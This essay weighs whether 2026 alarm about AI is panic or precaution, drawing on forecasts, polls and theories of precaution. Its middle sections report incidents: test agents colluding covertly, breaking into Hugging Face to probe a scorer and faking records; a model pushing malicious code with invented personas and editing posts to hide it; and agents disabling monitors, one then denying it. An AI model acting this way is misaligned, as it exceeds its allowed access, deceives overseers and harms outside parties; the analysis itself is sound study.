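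OpenAI's 2019 fears about GPT-2 were premature. People later used language models for spam and impersonation, but those models were much better than GPT-2, and the effects were smaller than many had feared. Meta reported that AI-related content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024.

The open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, is harder to judge because it consisted mostly of questions, such as whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. It had not predicted a disaster, so it wasn't proved wrong when companies ignored it and the six months passed without one. Its description of companies as locked in a race to build systems that nobody could reliably control has held up well.

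In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate committee that within two to three years AI might give many people the knowledge they lack to carry out large biological attacks. The three years ended in July 2026 with no publicly known attack of that kind. That doesn't settle whether he was right, because he was predicting an ability, which people could have without using.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's record is mixed. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he thought a small team with the right insight might build an AI that suddenly improved itself. So far, progress has come in steps, from companies spending billions of dollars on chips. But in early 2022 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave it 8%. AI reached the gold standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, though neither man had thought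 it likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo is probably the advocate with the best claim to foresight. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year account of what AI might look like up to 2026. He correctly predicted that chatbots would become popular and that models would work through problems in many steps. He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy well in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and he was too pessimistic about propaganda.

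That success drew attention to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and two others. In it, a fictional American company automates programming in March 2027 and AI research later that year. By September the company has evidence that its best system is working against it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control, though a very small group of people ends up with enormous power.

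*AI 2027* described a plausible course of events, not a firm forecast, but much of it can be checked. It predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems on a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, and the best published score that August was about 75%. When Kokotajlo and a co-author graded their forecasts for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that speed, programming would be automated in early 2028, about a year late. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate back to around 2030, but in 2026 his group again expected AI to match the AI companies' researchers in 2027.

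The scenario, if anything, predicted misbehaviour too late. The company in the scenario concludes in January 2027 that a model could hack into outside servers if it escaped. OpenAI's agents actually broke into outside servers six months earlier.

### Why being right about capabilities is not enough

Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expected AI to become extremely capable, so rapid progress can't show which of them is right about extinction. It is weak evidence about whether people can control such systems or whether a failure would be permanent.

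The 2022 tournament offers some evidence that accuracy about near-term AI progress is separate from judgement about extinction risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among the skilled forecasters and 3% among the AI specialists. When the organisers later checked the short-term forecasts, they found no meaningful relationship between a person's accuracy and how likely that person thought extinction was. Someone who predicted the Olympiad result deserves more trust about the next mathematical milestone, but not obviously about extinction risk.

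Cases of AI systems defying their developers are better evidence, because on this question the two sides expected different things.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test had 898 tasks. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those 198 were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents working on these tasks apart from one another and off the internet.

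The agents got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they had read that a scorer would also check their methods, and they spent most of their effort looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the test contained no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

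The harm was real but limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI added that agents had copied some private test data to a public page and broken into an application run by a customer of another cloud company. The agents then gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said that its customers' data was not affected, and that one of its security alerts led it to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown party.

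LeCun's verdict that the incident was preventable looks right, and plenty of evidence supports the view that people failed to contain the agents. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions another alert on 27 June. OpenAI was not running the monitors it used elsewhere on these tests, and it calculates that they would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software controls, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

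But while better containment would have stopped the agents, the lack of it doesn't explain why they tried. Some reasoned that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. One held back until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained faked records of what an agent had done, all on a small scale. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

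Safety advocates had predicted something like this. In a 2008 paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of Geoffrey Hinton's argument about subgoals. He wrote that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would break into other machines, acquire resources and resist being turned off. The July agents did break into machines and gather resources for a goal about as trivial as chess. They fit the rest of his prediction less well. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and others refused to take part. The agents also rarely seemed to be hiding from people, since they tampered with records mainly to deceive the scorer. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader wrote that "what was predicted has been observed", but admitted predicting only the broad pattern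 and none of the details.

Other commenters on that page objected to calling the investigation independent. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and a list of seven questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't query the main model, and they relied on AI, largely a model that had played a minor part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They say they stand by their conclusions, but a wider investigation might have found something worse.

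### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem the same month, which did not involve an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* from August describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, using seven models. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

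In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but added that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

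The software developer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing safeguards. AISI accepts much of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. But it says this doesn't fully explain the behavior, since the agent did the same in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

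In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in a simulation to test whether the model simply thought that everyone it met was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but its reasons didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that going ahead would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model's unsound arguments always favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas an agent that was merely confused should sometimes have made the opposite mistake.

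Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in the company's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These runs started from a chosen point in the original transcript, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how often the model would attack someone in ordinary use. Such behaviour seems to be rare. After earlier incidents in which a partner's test accidentally connected Claude to the internet, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review found the four cases Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

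According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models did better because their training improved or because they more easily notice when someone is testing them.

### Agents that switched off their monitors

On 20 October OpenAI reported two cases from ordinary coding work inside the company. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol disabled alerts to the security team. It took an earlier instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app as a reason to stop the alerts too. In the other case, which came to light three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a program's monitor while moving the program to match an existing one, then told its user it had not.

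According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, neither case led to the hacking of an outside website or service. OpenAI suggested they might be examples of "benign" over-persistence, but according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), it had no "satisfying explanation" and was building tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

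An engineer would ask why an agent had the power to remove its own monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) mentions several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, so the gap was not a single oversight. The false denial is more worrying, because excessive obedience doesn't explain it. It could still have been an honest error, since models often give wrong accounts of their own work. Two cases are too few to tell, but if such errors always hid the removal of a monitor, they would be unlikely to be chance.

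### What each reading predicts

The two readings are compatible, and OpenAI accepts both. Harm requires both a leaky sandbox and an agent that tries to get out of it. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves. The dispute is about which problem will matter more as models improve.

If poor containment is the main cause, serious incidents should become rarer as companies isolate their tests, monitor every run and stop setting impossible tasks, even as models become more capable. Careful companies should have fewer incidents than careless ones, and incidents should be very rare in products with their safeguards on. Serious attacks by such products would be evidence against this explanation, as would new escapes from systems that outside experts had judged secure. The October cases are already weak evidence against it, because they happened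 after OpenAI tightened its controls in August and involved agents doing routine work on models that the public could also use. But those agents did far less damage than the agents in July.

If the main cause of misbehaviour is the way companies train AI to reach goals, better sandboxes will only hide the problem for a while. More capable models should then misbehave in more settings, including when the task is possible and the instructions are clear, and they should start to conceal it from people as well as from automated scorers. It would count against this explanation if models became more capable but misbehaved less in situations they couldn't distinguish from real work. The newer Claude models would be a good example only if they behave well because of better training, rather than because they spotted the test. Researchers therefore need tests that models can't recognise, or a way to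 measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

The strongest version of the misconduct reading, in which AI systems have lasting aims of their own and work against people to achieve them, has little support so far. The July agents' misconduct was aimed at passing a test, and Mythos 5's was aimed at finishing an exercise. When AISI checked whether two earlier Claude models would sabotage safety research on their own initiative, neither did, though the institute couldn't rule out that the models had detected the test. Observations now support the weaker claim, made in 2008, that capable agents will sometimes deceive people and break into other organisations' systems to finish an assigned task.

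## How to tell precaution from panic

Some alarm is reasonable when AI agents hack into another company to pass a test. Calling the alarm a panic implies that it was disproportionate, which is one of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic. Polls can't settle whether it was, but they can show how well the public mood of September 2026 fitted the other four criteria: concern, consensus, hostility and volatility.

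### The criteria that observers can check

Americans are concerned about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that chose their participants at random. It leaves out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that a fifth of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while a survey of a random sample found 3%. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021 the first group was about twice as large as the second.

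Many people also fear that AI threatens human survival, but the share depends on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could do so. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% said yes when pollsters asked in October whether there was a "high risk" of extinction. More saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or of many jobs disappearing (65%).

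Most of this concern predates Jacob Coxon's resignation. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% by June 2026. General opinion changed little in September. In Quinnipiac polls, 55% said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so at the end of September. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Yet 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Fear of extinction may still have jumped, but few pollsters had asked about it in the same words just before.

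Fear of extinction from AI has been hard to spread. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about dangers to jobs and children worked best. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after many AI scientists signed a statement about the risk in 2023. AI still meets the criterion of concern for a moral panic, though concern has grown over several years more than in a sudden outburst.

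The consensus is weaker. Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are more concerned than excited, but the parties disagree about how serious the danger is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The gap is fairly new. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45%. President Trump calls the warnings a "hoax". Goode and Ben-Yehuda require agreement only within a definite part of society, so liberals alone might meet their criterion, but the country as a whole doesn't agree that the threat is grave.

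There is plenty of hostility, but it has no single target. Luccioni and LaCroix mention activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and others who vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But much of this anger is about electricity, jobs and money. Some is also aimed at the people giving the warnings. Sharp calls AI leaders "jittery and off-putting" and says some people "are just crazy". A classic folk devil is an outsider whom respectable people condemn, and executives who visit the White House and sign a pledge to police themselves don't fit that description well.

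Nobody can judge volatility yet. *Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо* reports that 64% of Americans polled by the Associated Press-NORC Center in October said AI was developing too fast, so the worry outlasted the first few weeks. But panics can last longer than three months, and newspapers' attention may fade even if opinion doesn't. There seems to be no published count of September's news coverage. Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, a review of the foreign press from 14 September, quotes a Der Spiegel commentator who would have dismissed such warnings six months earlier as publicity through fear but now found the alarm justified. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, thinks the industry persuaded the press to "hyperventilate". He may be right about the tone of many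 stories, but he has not measured how common that tone was.

### ChatGPT in the Dutch press

Researchers in Amsterdam tried to detect a technopanic as it formed. For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. They used a language model to rate every sentence that named ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a human coder's on a sample of 100. They also surveyed a panel of Dutch adults five times, starting with 2,216 people, about half of whom still answered in the last round. Participants reported which outlets they read, whether they had heard of ChatGPT, how much they expected it to change society, and whether for better or worse. The researchers combined each person's reading habits with each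 outlet's coverage to estimate what that person had seen.

If the press had been creating a panic, coverage should have grown and become more negative, and people who read the most negative outlets should have become more pessimistic. Instead, coverage rose early in the year and then declined. Its average tone barely changed, and the share of negative sentences fell. Over time, people came to expect ChatGPT to have a smaller and slightly better effect on society. People who read more news heard of ChatGPT sooner, but exposure to negative coverage had no measurable effect on people's opinions of it.

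That is good evidence against the idea that the press reliably turns any important new technology into a panic, but poor evidence about fear of extinction, because a warning about superintelligence would have counted only if the sentence happened to name ChatGPT. Chatbots in 2023 also couldn't break into anyone's network. It would be well worth running the same analysis on the months around Coxon's resignation. A steep rise in frightening stories and frightened readers would establish concern, but to show that the concern was disproportionate, the researchers would also have to measure the danger.

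### Is the panic upside down?

Luccioni and LaCroix think there is an inverted moral panic about AI. In Stanley Cohen's cases, editors, bishops and politicians condemned a group with little power. With AI, Luccioni and LaCroix say, the alarm comes mainly from the heads, chief scientists and big investors of the frontier companies, and its target is an imaginary, humanlike version of those companies' own software. They argue that the companies benefit, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful and a "rogue" machine is convenient to blame. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, talk of autonomous agents drew attention away from ordinary questions about OpenAI's security and legal responsibility.

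The point about blame is fair, because a company whose software breaks into someone else's computers should answer for it, even if the software behaved unexpectedly. The claim about who leads the alarm is only partly right. OpenAI's chief scientist published his warning two days before Coxon resigned, and Dario Amodei has been giving warnings for years. But in September a departing employee's post alarmed the public, and Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown only after it had spread. Other rich and powerful people in the industry, such as Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen, say the fear is nonsense. The companies' leaders are also unlikely people to lead a panic, because so few Americans trust them.

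Luccioni and LaCroix spend most of their paper arguing that "AI" is not one thing, and that people go wrong when they talk as if it were. By that reasoning, there isn't one panic about AI either. Yet they discuss objections to data centres, students booing at graduation speeches and fear of superintelligence under a single heading, when a town worried about its water supply could be right even if the people worried about extinction are wrong.

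### The sociologists' quarrel over disproportion

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about how to tell whether a reaction is out of proportion. In 1978 Stuart Hall and colleagues described the British alarm over mugging as a moral panic, partly because street robbery was not rising any faster than before. In a 1986 article, P. A. J. Waddington replied that robbery was still rising, and asked how anyone could know how much concern would have been proportionate. Hall's team had no scale for judging how many headlines or long prison sentences a given number of robberies warranted. Waddington concluded that "moral panic" was more a term of abuse than a tool of analysis. Sociologists used it for worries they didn't share, and he could hardly imagine them using it for concern about racist attacks or rape.

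In 2008, David Garland wanted to keep the concept of moral panic but use it more carefully. He thought people often forgot that a moral panic involves moral outrage, and that the public sees the offence as a symptom of something wrong with society. Some of the reaction to Coxon fits this description fairly well, since many people saw in it an industry that gets rich by risking other people's lives. But Garland also accepted that calling something a moral panic requires comparing the reaction with the facts of the problem, and he worried about applying such a dismissive label to people whose fear or grief might be justified.

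In 2001, the Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar raised the difficulty most relevant to AI. He was writing about nuclear accidents and environmental dangers, where experts disagree about the risk. Without an agreed measure of the risk, a sociologist can't show that the public's fear is excessive.

Later writers have the same problem. Greco and Brown, in *The Last Moral Panic*, define a moral panic as collective behaviour that is meant to correct a problem but rests on "an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat". This improves on the usual definition by separating panic from honest error, so officials who react sensibly to evidence that later proves misleading haven't panicked. But a critic then has to show both that the belief exaggerates the threat and that people hold it for bad reasons. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) simply calls the fear that AI will cause extinction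 "clearly exaggerated", and lists attempts to halt AI or regulate it heavily among the features of a panic. On that approach, anyone who proposes a strong remedy is panicking, even if the danger justifies it.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested a test that doesn't require measuring the danger directly. If attention to a problem rises sharply while the problem stays the same, at least one of the two levels of attention must be wrong. Between Monday 7 September and Thursday 10 September 2026, one post accumulated 150 million views, but little changed in AI itself. The evidence had changed in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped. The test doesn't show whether the public was too frightened in September or not frightened enough in August.

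Critics can also check warnings one at a time. In September Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. MK's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026) summarises a check by The Guardian, in which Gary Marcus said it was absurd to think the entire internet was vulnerable. He noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found one of Anthropic's leading models able to attack only small, weakly defended systems by itself. Alan Woodward, a security professor at the University of Surrey, said that the internet is too varied for one botnet to survive everywhere on it. The warning looks out of proportion, though people will know more by September 2027. The same article quotes a source familiar with Anthropic's thinking who conceded that the exact odds of extinction are probably unknown, which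 would mean that critics don't know the odds are low.

### When is precaution reasonable?

People have to act without knowing the odds, and philosophers have tried to work out when caution is then rational. In a 2006 article Stephen Gardiner began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Anyone who always followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued that it makes sense under four conditions:

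- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care fairly little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they couldn't accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic, and not merely conceivable.

Gardiner called his precautionary principle "core" because it covers only the clearest cases. AI meets some of its conditions. Paul Christiano says that nobody has a model from which to calculate the probability of a takeover, and almost anyone would find human extinction unacceptable. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton disagree about whether the threat is realistic, which is another condition. The principle also requires that people care little about the gains they would give up, and whether they do depends on the proposal. Most people would lose little they care about if safety testing delayed advanced AI by a year.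 Giving it up for good might mean giving up cures, which matter to people with fatal diseases. Gardiner's principle therefore supports modest precautions much more readily than permanent bans.

Cass Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* attacks a stronger principle, that governments should regulate whenever something might be harmful, even if the evidence is weak. He objects that it gives no guidance, because regulation can be harmful too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and an agency that holds back a drug until it is certain the drug is safe may let patients die. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid building AI, slowing it down, or doing nothing about it. Sunstein thinks people find it useful only because they notice one of the dangers and overlook the rest. Safety advocates may overlook the medicines that slowing AI could delay, while their opponents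 often treat delay as the only danger.

But Sunstein thinks governments may reasonably guard against the worst case when an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, provided they look for the cheapest way to do so and take account of the new risks they create. In practice, he and Gardiner would probably agree about many cases.

One way to limit the burden of precaution is to adopt rules that take effect only when a particular danger sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, called such rules "if-then commitments" in 2024. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get that help from it. Such rules should appeal to sceptics, because someone who is sure that AI will never become dangerous expects the rules never to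 take effect and so loses almost nothing by agreeing to them.

The hard part is choosing the danger sign. In 2023 an American executive order imposed reporting duties on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that Luccioni and LaCroix say was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. They prefer the example of the Montreal Protocol, under which scientific panels regularly review the evidence and propose changes. Testing what a model can do is more relevant than counting calculations, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If capabilities rise suddenly, the sign may also appear too late. And a company that sets its own conditions can drop them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A few years ago, many people would probably have accepted "an AI escapes its testing environment and hacks another company" as a danger sign, but when it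 happened, there was no public agreement about what had to stop.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should stop trying to base policy on the probability of extinction from AI. In a 2024 essay, they considered three ways to estimate it. Insurers estimate risk from similar past events, but there are none in this case. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI takeover. The third method is personal judgement, and they see no reason for a government to restrict people's freedom because of a forecaster's hunch that the government can't check.

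Their longer essay of April 2025, "AI as Normal Technology", explains what they would do instead. They consider AI as important as electricity was, but call it "normal" because they think people will be able to control it. They also think its effects will take decades to arrive, because hospitals, courts and factories change slowly even when the technology improves fast. They want governments to use that time to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it whatever its source. That includes reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, fixing vulnerable software, and strengthening defences against disease that would also help in a natural epidemic. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because society would then have fewer defenders and be in more trouble if one of those companies failed.

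Resilience is attractive because people can support it without agreeing about superintelligence. But a government can't avoid judging probabilities altogether. If it turns down a costly safety measure, it is acting as though the danger were too small to justify the cost, even if nobody writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that probability estimates are unreliable, but this is as much an objection to confident inaction as to confident restriction.

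Resilience also assumes that there will be something left to recover, so it is a much more sensible answer to a cyberattack or an epidemic than to a permanent loss of control. Safety advocates dispute the timing too. In a reply in July 2025, Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project pointed out that people had quickly started using chatbots at work, often without waiting for their employers to decide. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts also does not protect against an accident that happens before a product goes on sale. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents did their damage during a test inside OpenAI.

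The two sides are closer than one would guess from their slogans. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, including Daniel Kokotajlo. They agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that companies should be more open about what they are building, and that a secret, sudden leap in AI research would be bad. They also agreed that AI able to do practically everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years, but they still disagreed about how likely that was.

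### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show how much a decision depends on the probability of disaster. Suppose a safety measure costs 0.5% of a year's world output and removes 10% of the risk of a disaster that would cost ten years' output.

If the probability of the disaster is *p*, the measure saves *p* × 10% × 1,000 units on average, or 100*p*. This is more than the measure's cost of 0.5 units whenever *p* is above 0.5%. In general, the measure is worth taking if *p* is greater than cost ÷ (share of risk removed × size of loss). The table changes one input at a time.

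| Change | Cost | Share of risk removed | Loss | Worth it if probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Ten times the cost | 5 | 10% | 1,000 | 5% |
| Much less effective | 0.5 | 1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| Much more effective | 0.5 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A tenth of the loss | 0.5 | 10% | 100 | 5% |
| A million times the loss | 0.5 | 10% | 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000005% |

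The skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the AI specialists gave 3%. With the original inputs, which put the measure's cost at 0.5 units, the specialists should accept it and the forecasters should narrowly reject it. Both groups should accept the measure if it cost 0.3 units and reject it if it cost 5, but they would still disagree at 1 or 2. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of eight can therefore agree on whether to take a precaution if its cost is low or high enough.

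A measure's effectiveness matters as much as the danger. People argue about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%, but few try to estimate whether an audit or a pause would remove a tenth of it or a hundredth. The calculation can also include Sunstein's point that precautions can create new dangers. If slowing down added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of some other loss of 1,000 units, perhaps because a more careless country took the lead, its expected harm would rise by one unit. The chance of catastrophe would then have to exceed 1.5% to justify slowing down.

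The last row shows why the method becomes unreliable when losses are enormous. Someone who counts all the people who might live in the future can easily get a loss a million times as large, and then a probability of one in 200 million justifies the measure. People could claim a probability that high for almost any frightening story. Suppose the real probability is one in 100 million. The measure then saves one unit and costs half a unit, so it seems worth taking. But if it also had one chance in 100 million of unexpectedly causing an equally vast disaster, that would add a loss of ten units, and the measure would no longer seem worth taking. Nobody can tell such tiny probabilities apart. Philosophers call a similar puzzle Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet.

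Like Gardiner's condition about realistic outcomes, this is a reason to ignore probabilities too small for any evidence to support. Most safety advocates don't need such small probabilities to make their case, because they think the danger is above 1%. At 5%, the original measure is worth ten times its cost, even without counting future generations.

### Questions to ask of a warning

Anyone who hears a warning can ask what the speaker wants done about it, then ask the same five questions about each proposal. A moderate proposal would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down. A drastic one, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, would ban the development of superintelligence, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

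| Question | Independent safety standards | A ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What is supposed to happen, and has anyone seen it start? | Agents escape, deceive people or help attackers; all of these have happened on a small scale | People permanently lose control; so far there is evidence only for some early steps |
| How likely must the danger be to justify the cost? | Perhaps under 1%, if the standards are cheap and work fairly well | Much more, because the lost benefits could be very large |
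| What new dangers would it create? | False reassurance, or standards that the biggest companies write for themselves | Secret projects, and conflict with countries that refuse to join |
| What would show that it was no longer needed? | Few serious incidents, even in tests that models can't recognise | A reliable way to control superintelligence, which is hard to prove without building one |
| What if it turns out to be a mistake? | Legislators can relax the rules | They can lift the ban, but people will have lost years of benefits |

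The standards are a reasonable precaution for anyone who isn't almost certain that AI is harmless or that standards don't work. Supporting the ban requires a much stronger belief that AI is dangerous. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%, could reasonably support it, and a forecaster who puts the chance at 0.4% could reasonably oppose it. So someone can support a ban without panicking. It is a worse sign if they can't say what harm the ban would do or what would change their minds. People who oppose every rule should have to answer the same questions about their own position, and also say what happens if they are wrong, because a loss of control could be permanent.

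Americans' answers to polls in September were mostly moderate. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported the standards. Given four options for the pace of AI, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. The Blaze reports a Politico poll in which 48% supported a pause, so support for drastic measures was substantial. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. It is hard to slow down and still develop AI faster than China, but people in a panic would be unlikely to worry about that competition.
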